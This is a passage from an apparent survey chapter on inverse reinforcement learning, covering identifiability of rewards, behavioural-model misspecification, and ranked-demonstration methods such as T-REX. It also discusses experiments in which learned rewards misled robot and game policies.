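| Creature of habit | 0, 0, 0 | None | 0 |

The maximizer is the Boltzmann driver from the previous section, whose reward for a route of frequency $p$ is $R = \ln p$. The minimizer prefers low rewards and takes each route with probability proportional to $e^{-R}$, where $R = -\ln p$. The minus signs cancel, so both drivers take the routes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The habitual driver takes them at the same rates whatever their rewards. Observing more mornings can't favour one explanation over another, because any given log is equally probable under all three.

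The minimizer model has by far the largest predicted gain, because under it 90 of the 100 mornings were mistakes. A large predicted gain is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

We know from our experience of commuters that they don't seek out the worst route. Other non-maximizing planners are more plausible, such as a driver who still avoids B because of old roadworks.

Watching the driver in other towns can help when the only problem is that several rewards make the same behaviour optimal, but a driver who maximizes a reward and one who minimizes its negative would behave identically in every town. Mindermann and Armstrong add a result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. Whatever policy the learner follows, there is a reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Without assumptions about the planner, the learner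 can't rule that reward out.

### Why simplicity doesn't choose between them

One reply is that the minimizer is a contrived explanation and a learner should prefer simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong test this idea, measuring the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them.

Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour must together produce the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few very short instructions can turn the policy into a bad explanation, so some bad explanations are among the simplest possible. One pairs a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. Another pairs a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for everything else. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction,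 so a planner that minimizes the negative of a reward is about as simple an explanation as one that maximizes the reward.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The argument assumes a reasonable language, in which operations such as negation are short to write.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the bad ones. A realistic planner would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for something, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even without the conjecture, the result about signs is enough to undermine a claim to beat the demonstrator, because if simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its negative, it can't distinguish the best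 policy from the worst.

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they didn't get from observation. They call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let a learner infer the rest. The methods described below can be read as different choices of normative assumption.

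### Unlimited data and narrow tasks

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument about a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Such a learner would still have to find a reasonable account of what the person wants, which Christiano regards as an open problem.

A perfect model of a person's behaviour reproduces the person's mistakes, so better prediction doesn't help the learner do better than the person. For that, the learner needs to know which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely.

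He makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people may act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors may be roughly right. He thinks such a model can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The simulated helicopter in the previous section fits the exception well because its controller's errors were random noise. Success on such a task is evidence about tasks with similar errors, but we usually have to judge whether the errors are similar without knowing the true reward.

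### What an observer can misjudge

*Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) discusses three things besides the planner that a learner can get wrong: the actions open to a person, the information the person has, and the person's long-term plans.

If a learner wrongly thinks that a person could have done something, it may infer that the person strongly prefers not to do it. In the route example, a learner that doesn't know the driver's van is too wide for the tunnel would conclude that the driver dislikes the tunnel.

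A learner can misinterpret a demonstrator who knows less or more than it does. Someone who walks to a café, not knowing it has closed, may look as if they wanted a walk. Someone who knows more than the learner may look irrational while doing the best thing available. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) addresses a related problem, that limited attention biases the simplified picture of a task that people plan with. The learner's picture can also be too simple, because the features a designer chooses inevitably miss some things the expert cared about, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

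To show how plans mislead, Steinhardt and Evans ran an inference on an imaginary procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task. She loses 1 point for working. The reward for finishing is unknown and shrinks very slightly each day. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last day.

One learner assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random noise. After she put the task off for six days, it assigned a high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the work. Acting for her at that point, it would have dropped the task and predicted an improvement on her own behavior. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed her behavior to heavy noise. A second learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate outcomes.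 It never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

The second learner did better because its designers had anticipated this bias. If they hadn't, testing its predictions might not have revealed the bias. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a learner that infers they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly 99% of the time. A learner that infers the correct goal but makes small errors about the plan could easily predict less accurately.

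Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. A model in which Bob values smoking could predict his behaviour accurately in a wide range of situations, but people who know about addiction may still think that he doesn't value it. Steinhardt and Evans mention, as possible evidence, that decisions tend to match people's values better when people have spent more time and effort on them. A learner could then treat hasty choices as the likelier mistakes. But this is another normative assumption, and they call turning it into a practical and safe algorithm a challenging problem.

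### Learning the planner from data

If designers can't list every bias, perhaps the learner can discover them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because someone who always minimizes a reward is as consistent as someone who always maximizes it, so they test two further assumptions, adding each separately.

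One version assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks. Suppose we know what the routes are worth in another town, and the driver took the best one most often there. That rules out the noisy minimizer, provided that the driver plans the same way at home. The other version uses no known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

The simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Some were optimal, some planned only a few steps ahead, some discounted hyperbolically, and some were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each type had a version with Boltzmann noise and one without. A neural network served as the planner, taking a map and a reward and producing a policy.

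With known rewards, the learner trained this network on 7,000 demonstrated policies and then searched for the rewards that explained another 1,000. Without known rewards, it first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrated policies. The score was the true reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

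| Method | All demonstrators | Optimal, no noise | Hyperbolic ("naive"), no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 86.4 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 79.7 | 73.9 | 74.4 |
| Learned planner, some known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.1 |
| Learned planner, starts near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 87.5 |
| Learned planner, random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planning, assumes nearly optimal | 71.9 | 98.1 | 96.1 |

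The learned planners did best on average. The method with a random start used the same demonstrations and network as the method above it, but without the near-optimal starting point it scored almost nothing. This result is a practical counterpart of Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network far outweighed the benefit of learning biases. The results for the optimal and hyperbolic demonstrators support this, since exact planning scored highest on both even though its assumption was wrong for the hyperbolic one. But exact planning averaged only 71.9% over all demonstrators, so it must have done much worse on some of the others. The better choice therefore depends on the demonstrator's biases.

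These scores measure how close the learner came to the maximum, not how much it gained over the demonstrator. The demonstrators were also simulated, and they planned the same way in every grid. Shah and colleagues call this consistency a strong assumption for people, who probably use different shortcuts in different tasks.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also relies on known rewards but doesn't model a planner. It trains directly on pairs of behaviours and rewards to predict the reward from the behaviour. It can therefore learn from behaviour that indicates a goal without being an efficient attempt to reach it. If people reliably glance at the cup they want, the glance is as useful as a successful grasp. Its results improve smoothly with more data. To apply it to a new task, we have to assume that behaviour indicates goals there in the same way as in the training examples.

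### When the behavioural model is nearly right

A learner might not need to know the demonstrator's exact bias if a nearly correct behavioural model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong and colleagues proved a bound to this effect. It assumes the concavity condition from the previous section and that only one reward fits the demonstrator best.

They work out what the bound means for a demonstrator who plans with the wrong discount factor. If the person uses $\gamma^*$ and the model uses $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence between the two, on which the bound depends, is at most

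$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this limit is 40. By comparison, a person who always takes the same action has a divergence of only 1.39 from a model that chooses among four at random. So the formula shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but it guarantees very little for a difference of this size.

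In one experiment, ten people played a lunar-landing game in which the landing pad could be off to one side. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough across. A learner that treats such players as nearly optimal will tend to infer that the pad is closer to the starting position than it is.

Hong and colleagues trained a policy to copy the players. They then gave the learner a series of behavioural models that moved step by step from a near-optimal player towards the copy. The error in the inferred pad position fell as the model approached the copy, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

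This is good evidence that a better model of people's mistakes can improve the inferred reward. However, the unknown reward was a single number, and the researchers knew where the pad was when they recorded the players. A learner that has only a log can't check its model against a known reward, as the previous section explained.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that the bound measures error by the squared distance between reward parameters, because two rewards can be very close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, a reward of 0.01 for route A and −0.01 for route C is very close to its own negative, but route A is better under the first and route C is better under the second. Skalse and Abate also object that real problems usually have many best-fitting rewards, and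 that Hong and colleagues leave open whether the concavity condition normally holds.

Skalse and Abate instead compare rewards using a distance that ignores their overall scale and is zero only when two rewards order all policies the same way. By this measure, they find that very mild errors in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

If the driver had split 34, 33 and 33 across the three routes, a tiny error in the model could change which one looks best. At a temperature of 1, the top two routes differ by 0.03 points, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. At a temperature of 100, the difference is 3 points for the same log. How much the error matters therefore depends on the temperature, which can't be determined from the log.

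### Several demonstrators with different biases

A learner with several demonstrators can compare them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) proposes IRLEED, which gives each demonstrator $i$ a bias $\epsilon_i$ and a precision $\beta_i$. If the true reward has weights $\theta$, demonstrator $i$ acts as though the weights were $\theta + \epsilon_i$, with Boltzmann noise that shrinks as $\beta_i$ grows. The model represents a systematic error as a large $\epsilon_i$ with a large $\beta_i$, so the demonstrator consistently pursues the wrong reward.

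Behaviour depends only on the product $\beta_i(\theta + \epsilon_i)$, so the data can't separate the shared reward $\theta$ from the biases $\epsilon_i$. A shared reward of zero, with each demonstrator's whole reward counted as bias, fits just as well. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward isn't the only best fit and that they can't guarantee recovering it. In practice they penalize large biases.

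This penalty acts as a normative assumption. Suppose all demonstrators have the same known precision. Each one's own reward is then $r_i = \theta + \epsilon_i$, and the shared reward $\theta$ that minimizes the sum of squared biases $\epsilon_i$ is the average of the $r_i$. Using the penalty therefore amounts to assuming that the demonstrators' errors cancel out.

Suppose three drivers choose as though route A were better than B by 3, 1 and −1 points. The average is 1, so the learner recommends A. If A really is better by 1 point, the first driver overrates it by 2, the third underrates it by 2, and the recommendation is right. Now suppose all three have heard a false rumour about delays on A, which lowers its apparent value by 2 points. They choose as though A were better by 1, −1 and −3 points, so the average is −1 and the learner recommends B. It also treats the only driver who still prefers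 A as biased in A's favour. With a single driver, the smallest possible bias is zero, so the method reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann model.

Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated three demonstrators landing a spacecraft, each of which always took the action with the highest value according to its own distorted value function. The average demonstrator earned 57% of what the best one earned. IRLEED reached 130% of the best demonstrator's return when it could practise in the simulator and 114% when it worked only from the recordings. The method it builds on, which doesn't model biases, reached 94% with the simulator and 99% without it. This is direct evidence that a learner can beat even the best of several demonstrators who err consistently.

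In the IRLEED experiments, a separate, randomly initialized neural network generated each demonstrator's distortion, so the demonstrators had no misconception in common. In the grid experiments, the biases came from a distribution with a mean of zero. This setting matches IRLEED's assumption very closely, and IRLEED did 30.3% better on average than maximum-entropy IRL in it.

They also used recordings of skilled people playing two Atari games. When they added these to recordings of a simulated expert, IRLEED's score rose from 768 to 910 on Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 on Qbert. Trained on the human recordings alone, it scored 123 and 1,087. Beliaev and Pedarsani attribute these low scores to differences in colour and timing between the web-browser recordings and the simulator. The test therefore shows that human data can usefully supplement simulated data, but not whether the method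 can correct shared human mistakes and outperform the people who make them.

### Errors that leave the best action on top

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows, for three standard behavioural models and assuming unlimited data, how wrong the model can be before the learner recommends the wrong policy. One of its tests is whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. If it does, a learner that optimizes the inferred reward perfectly will do as well as possible under the true reward, and so will beat any suboptimal demonstrator.

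The optimality assumption fails this test for every kind of error. The Boltzmann model passes for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and takes the truly best action most often in each state, even if the demonstrator's noise doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula. For example, it passes for someone who takes the best action 70% of the time and otherwise chooses at random.

For the driver with three routes, the condition is that A is the best route. The theorem therefore explains why methods based on Boltzmann noise can succeed with many kinds of imperfect people, but it does not apply when a person's usual choice is a mistake.

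A stricter test requires the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly. The Boltzmann model passes this test only if the temperature is its only error. Both tests are all-or-nothing, so Skalse and Abate later developed the distance described above.

The results are worse for errors about how the person plans ahead. None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. None tolerates any error in the assumed effects of actions either. Skalse and Abate show that this holds for a broad class of behavioural models, so a learned planner may well have the same weakness.

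An error in the discount factor can turn a gain into a loss. For example, a person repeatedly chooses between a treat worth 1 now and one worth 3 two steps later. If the right discount factor is 0.9, the later treat is worth $0.81 \times 3 = 2.43$, so waiting is better. But the person plans with a discount factor of 0.5, which makes the later treat seem worth only 0.75. With Boltzmann noise at a temperature of 1, the person takes the immediate treat 56% of the time and earns 1.63 on average.

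A learner that is given the temperature and the value of the immediate treat, but assumes that the person plans with a discount factor of 0.9, infers that the later treat is worth 0.93. It always takes the immediate treat and predicts a gain of 0.11 over the person, but it loses 0.63. A learner that accounts for the person's short-sightedness infers the correct value of 3, always waits, and gains 0.80.

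The second learner still needs a reason to judge the outcome with a discount factor of 0.9. If the person cares so little about the future that 0.5 is the right factor, waiting is worth 0.75 against 1 for the immediate treat, and the learner that takes the treat now is the one that improves on the person. The record of choices is the same whether the right factor is 0.5 or 0.9.

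## Learning from ranked demonstrations

The person who usually takes the small treat might say, looking back, that waiting worked out better. That judgement isn't in the record of choices, and it gives the learner a reason to wait that doesn't depend on any model of how the person plans.

In learning from ranked demonstrations, a judge, who may be the demonstrator or somebody else, orders the recorded attempts from worst to best, and the learner looks for a reward that gives the better attempts higher returns. The ranking only compares the attempts with each other, so the best one has to score above the rest but may score below behaviour nobody recorded. The learner can therefore predict a gain over the demonstrator. The optimality assumption rules this out, because it only allows rewards under which no available policy beats the demonstrator.

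The learner still has to assume that the judge's order agrees with the true reward. This is often easier to accept than the optimality assumption, since people who play a game badly can usually tell good play from bad. But judges make systematic errors. The delivery driver who thinks the job is to minimize distance would pass that mistake on to the learner by ranking the shortest trips first.

### Beating the average, then beating the best

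Suppose the driver who took routes A, B and C on 60, 30 and 10 mornings ranks them, with A best and C worst. We can rewrite the actual gain from always taking A as

$$0.4v_A - 0.3v_B - 0.1v_C = 0.3\,(v_A - v_B) + 0.1\,(v_A - v_C)$$

Both brackets are positive, so the gain is positive whatever the routes' exact values. We couldn't determine the sign from the log alone. If the driver instead ranks C first and A last, the learner should always take C, although the driver took it on only 10 mornings. The gain is then $0.6\,(v_C - v_A) + 0.3\,(v_C - v_B)$, which is again positive.

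In both cases the learner beats the driver's average by repeating the driver's best mornings. It can't beat the best morning this way, because the ranking doesn't cover routes the driver never took. To beat the best morning, the learner has to describe the attempts by shared features and use the ranking to infer the value of new combinations of those features.

### Each ranked pair limits the weights

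Write $\Phi_\tau$ for the feature totals of one recorded attempt $\tau$, also called a trajectory. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the judge puts attempt $j$ above attempt $i$, the weights must satisfy

$$w \cdot (\Phi_j - \Phi_i) > 0$$

This is a half-space constraint. With two features, each pair of weights is a point on a plane, and the constraint keeps the points on one side of a line through the origin. The zero reward always violates the constraint because it scores every attempt equally.

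Suppose a judge ranks three trips. Trip 1 was 20 kilometres with one near miss, trip 2 was 16 kilometres with three near misses, and trip 3 was 30 kilometres with none. The judge likes trip 1 best. Let the reward subtract $k$ for each kilometre and $m$ for each near miss. Ranking trip 1 above trip 2 implies $m > 2k$, and ranking it above trip 3 implies $m < 10k$. A near miss is therefore worse than 2 extra kilometres but not as bad as 10.

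A route that nobody has driven, with 22 kilometres and no near misses, gains $m - 2k$ over trip 1, which is positive under every remaining pair of weights. The learner can justify claiming that this route beats the best recorded trip, as long as only distance and near misses matter and the weights per kilometre and per near miss are constant. Another new route, with 14 kilometres and two near misses, gains $6k - m$ over trip 1. That could be positive or negative, so the learner would need another comparison to tell whether the route is better.

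In a second 2019 paper, which introduced a method called D-REX, Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of all policies never leaves more possible weights than knowing only which policy is optimal, because the ranking includes every comparison with the optimal policy. They also calculate that if the learner could draw constraints at random, each would remove about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would remove more than 99%.

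They add that drawing random constraints isn't feasible in practice, and real rankings can do much worse than random ones. Twelve ranked attempts make 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55. If the attempts all differ from each other in the same way, even those 11 may amount to a single constraint.

### How T-REX works

Brown and colleagues built T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) to replace hand-picked features with a neural network that takes a state and outputs a reward $\hat r(s)$. In their Atari experiments, the state was four successive screen frames, with the score and remaining lives hidden so that the network couldn't read them. The learner doesn't need to know which buttons the demonstrator pressed.

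The fitted return of an attempt, $\hat J(\tau)$, is the sum of $\hat r(s)$ over its states. T-REX turns two fitted returns into a probability that the judge prefers attempt $j$ to attempt $i$:

$$P(\tau_j \text{ preferred to } \tau_i) = \frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The loss for each ranked pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the judge's preference, and the learner adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. If the preferred attempt has a fitted return of 3 and the other has 1, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the returns are swapped, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

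The formula is the Boltzmann model with two options and $\beta = 1$, but it describes the judge's choice between attempts instead of the demonstrator's choice between actions. The learner no longer has to model the demonstrator's mistakes, but it must assume that the judge's mistakes are random and less likely when one attempt is much better than the other.

The size of a predicted gain is as arbitrary here as it was with an unknown temperature. If the network already orders every pair correctly, doubling its rewards reduces the loss further, from 0.13 to 0.02 in the example. The difference in fitted reward between two attempts therefore depends partly on when training stops.

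A dozen attempts provide very little data for a neural network, so T-REX cuts them into pieces. In most of the Atari games, it drew 6,000 pairs of snippets, each between 50 and 100 observations long, and gave each snippet the rank of the game it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because a bad game can contain a good stretch. T-REX also chose the pairs so that the snippet from the better game never started earlier than the one from the worse game. Brown and colleagues found that this helped, probably in part because it encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses. That assumption is sensible for many Atari games, but it comes from the designers rather than the ranking.

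Finally, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a policy on the learned reward. For Atari, the policy trained for 50 million frames without seeing the score or receiving further human feedback. T-REX therefore needs an environment to practise in, although it learns the reward entirely from the recordings and their ranks.

### When is a learned reward accurate enough?

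The D-REX paper includes a condition that guarantees a gain over the demonstrator, however the learner obtained its reward. Suppose the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights, ignoring signs, add up to at most 1. Let $\epsilon(s)$ be its error in state $s$, so that $R^*(s) = \hat R(s) + \epsilon(s)$. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then beats the average demonstration if

$$J(\pi^* \mid R^*) - J(D \mid R^*) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

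- $J(\pi^* \mid R^*)$ is the highest true return that any policy can earn, and $\pi^*$ is a policy that earns it.
- $J(D \mid R^*)$ is the average true return of the recorded demonstrations.
- $\epsilon_\Phi$ compares the feature counts of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ and takes the largest difference on any single feature.
- $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the inferred reward, in either direction, in any state.
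- $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the total weight of all the time steps.

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy, and the right side is an upper bound on how far the learned policy falls short. The learned policy's feature counts differ from the optimal policy's by at most $\epsilon_\Phi$, and because the weights add up to at most 1, this loses at most $\epsilon_\Phi$ of return. The inferred reward can also be too high by up to $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ at every step of the learned policy and too low by up to the same amount at every step of the optimal one, which explains the factor of 2. The learned policy therefore beats the demonstrator whenever the left side is larger.

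With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount weights sum to 100, so a reward error of 0.01 per state can lower the return by up to 2. If the best policy earns 50 and the demonstrations average 45, the learned policy's feature counts must be within 3 of the optimal policy's to guarantee that it beats the demonstrations. This requirement is strict, because a feature that ranges from 0 to 1 can have a count as high as 100.

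If the demonstrator is optimal, the left side is zero and the right side can't be negative, so the condition fails, which agrees with the circular argument. If the demonstrator is suboptimal, the learner can't check the condition, because measuring the demonstrator's shortfall, the reward error or the optimal policy's feature counts would require the true reward.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Suppose the true reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the learner infers exactly half of it. Both rewards have the same optimal policies, so the learner can still perform optimally. But the reward error is as large as 0.5, which makes the right side at least 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. No demonstrator can fall short by more than 100, so the condition fails. Rankings don't determine the scale of a reward, so a T-REX reward could easily fail the condition while leading to an excellent policy.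 The condition is more useful for explaining why a weak demonstrator and an accurate reward help than as a practical test.

### T-REX against its demonstrators

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forward as far as possible. The demonstrators were programs saved at intervals early in their training on the true reward, and the researchers ranked the demonstrations by true return. They also added a known penalty for effort to the learned reward. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight sets.

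On HalfCheetah, the best of the nine worst demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5, T-REX covered 46.9, and a policy trained on the true reward covered 199.1. The T-REX policy crawled like the demonstrators, but faster. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best demonstration covered 3.7 and T-REX covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 achieved by training on the true reward. On Ant, a four-legged robot, T-REX failed with the better set of demonstrations, covering 7.3 when the best demonstration covered 54.6. The learned reward tracked the true one less closely there.

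For each of eight Atari games, the learner received 12 playthroughs by a partly trained program. The table also includes a version in which crowd workers ranked the same playthroughs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Crowd accuracy | T-REX, crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
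| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and scored zero on Hero, which involves finding a way through a maze while pursuing several objectives. Two imitation methods that didn't use rankings never beat the best demonstration.

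The learned reward can be high for outcomes that no demonstrator achieved. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which never happened in the demonstrations. In Q*bert, the learned reward extrapolated poorly, but the policy still scored well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that was not in the demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues trained each policy three times and reported the run with the best average true score. Someone who used T-REX because the true reward was unknown couldn't choose the best run that way, so the reported scores overstate the performance they should expect.

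Beating the demonstrator is also weak evidence of absolute skill. The T-REX paper compares its results with those of Ibarz and colleagues, whose system learned from 3,400 comparisons collected during training and from demonstrations about 38 times better on average than T-REX's. That system beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, but it scored 1,200 on Enduro, where T-REX scored 587, and 19 on Pong, where T-REX scored −2. T-REX had much weaker demonstrators, which makes the left side of the condition large.

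### Human players and human judges

Most of the demonstrators were programs partway through training on the true reward. Such a program changes mostly in ways that raise its score, so whatever separates its later attempts from its earlier ones is likely to affect the true reward. A person's good and bad games may differ for other reasons, such as luck or a change of style.

Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human novices in five Atari games, again choosing 12 per game and ranking them by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in three games, scoring 6,869 against 875 on Q*bert, 1,092 against 470 on Space Invaders and 20,000 against 4,210 on Video Pinball. On Ms Pacman it scored 551, below the novices' average of 818, and on Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0 against a best of 2,600. Like Hero, these two games require the player to navigate a maze and balance different objectives.

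The crowd-worker experiment tested T-REX with rankings from imperfect judges. Workers watched pairs of videos and picked the better performance. The researchers collected six answers per pair, used the most common one and dropped pairs without a clear winner. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It did very poorly on Enduro, where the workers were right only 58.6% of the time, and in Pong it beat the average demonstration but not the best.

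In a more controlled test, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs when neighbours in the ranking of the Hopper demonstrations were swapped at random. Nine demonstrations make 36 pairs, so 15% is about five mistakes. Swapping neighbours mostly confuses attempts of similar quality, which is the kind of error that is most likely under the Bradley–Terry model. A judge who always overrates a flashy style would do more harm with fewer obvious mistakes, because the learner would treat the style as part of the goal.

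The novices' games had true rankings, and the crowd workers ranked games played by programs, so neither experiment tested human rankings of human play. The results don't cover the case that matters most outside a simulator, in which a person imperfectly ranks their own imperfect attempts.

### Two features that rise together

Suppose a judge ranks three attempts at a game from worst to best. Their distances and times alive are, in that order, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Every pair gives the same constraint on the reward weights, $w_1 + w_2 > 0$. A reward for distance alone fits the ranking, and so does a reward for survival alone.

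The learner now compares two new policies. One covers a distance of 10 and survives for 3, and the other covers no distance and survives for 10. The reward for distance scores them 10 and 0, so the learner picks the first policy. The reward for survival scores them 3 and 10, so it picks the second. Each policy scores higher than the best demonstration under the reward that favours it, and the ranking provides no evidence about which of these predicted improvements is real.

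Variety in the ranked attempts can matter more than their number. Adding attempts at (4, 4) and (5, 5) would create more pairs but wouldn't help. A single comparison could help if each attempt scored higher on a different feature. If the judge ranks (3, 2) above (2, 3), then $w_1 > w_2$, and the policy that covers a distance of 10 wins under every remaining pair of weights.

Without that comparison, a learner might split the credit equally. It would then score the two new policies 13 and 10, which gives the right choice if distance is the real goal. But a policy that stands still and survives for 20 would score 20, the highest of all, even though its true return would be lower than that of the worst demonstration. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it is likely to find such a policy if one is easy to reach.

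On Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured longer games ending in neither a large win nor a large loss. A weak player who loses slowly does better than one who loses quickly, so length and score probably rose together in the demonstrations. The resulting policy averaged −2, which beat the best demonstration's −6 but was still a loss.

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues trained a policy without demonstrations, using only a reward of 1 for every time step survived. It scored 5,584 on Beam Rider, 69 on Breakout, 17,074 on Q*bert, 624 on Space Invaders and −5.3 on Pong. The T-REX experiments used different demonstrations from the D-REX experiments, but all five scores are higher than T-REX's best demonstration in the same game. So in five of the seven games tested, a learner could have outscored that demonstration without any rankings.

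The other two games, Enduro and Seaquest, are better evidence for rankings. A player can do nothing in them and the game goes on indefinitely, so the survival policy scored 0 and 1, while T-REX scored 587 and 747. T-REX also beat the survival policy in every other game except Beam Rider. That exception may explain why crowd rankings that were wrong 37% of the time did no harm in Beam Rider.

### Rewards that rank correctly and lead to bad policies

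Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that checking a learned reward on new ranked pairs can guarantee little. Causal confusion here means giving credit to a feature that merely accompanies success. They simulated three robot-arm tasks, generated attempts by adding random actions to a trained expert's behaviour, and trained each reward on 52,326 pairs labelled using the true reward.

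| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failures weren't due to poor optimization. On the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4, a difference of 41.6. Under the true reward, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 37.2 lower than the other. It had made the robot fold its arm and spin very fast. In the training data, high joint speeds were slightly more common when reward was high, and the spinning was far faster than anything in the ranked attempts.

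The feeding robot made a subtler mistake by learning to push the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Nearly all the attempts approached the mouth from the front. Suppose they ended 10, 6 and 2 centimetres in front of it. The judge would rank the closest one best, which fits both a reward for being near the mouth and a reward for moving the spoon as far back as possible. A spoon five centimetres behind the mouth is worse than one at the mouth under the first reward but better under the second.

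Removing features that had no effect on the true reward greatly improved the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the learner needs. On the itch-scratching task, more data, a larger network and perfect labels all failed. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had successfully scratched, which gave the learner part of the answer.

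Hidden features also reduced performance. When the feeding robot couldn't observe the food, it succeeded 4% of the time with the learned reward, compared with 97% when it could. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time.

Tien and colleagues also simulated imperfect judges. Policy performance fell steeply, even though accuracy on new pairs stayed high and sometimes matched or exceeded the accuracy with a perfect judge. T-REX's tolerance for wrong pairs on Hopper therefore may not carry over to other tasks. When Tien and colleagues penalized the policy for leaving the training data, performance became even worse, because the agent learned to exploit the part of the program that estimated the penalty.

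Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds to provoke the same kind of error. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Attempts that go straight to the goal and stop there end with calm water, so the learner may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can achieve by standing still anywhere. In other tasks, the goal is in its usual place 90% of the time during training but can be elsewhere in the test.

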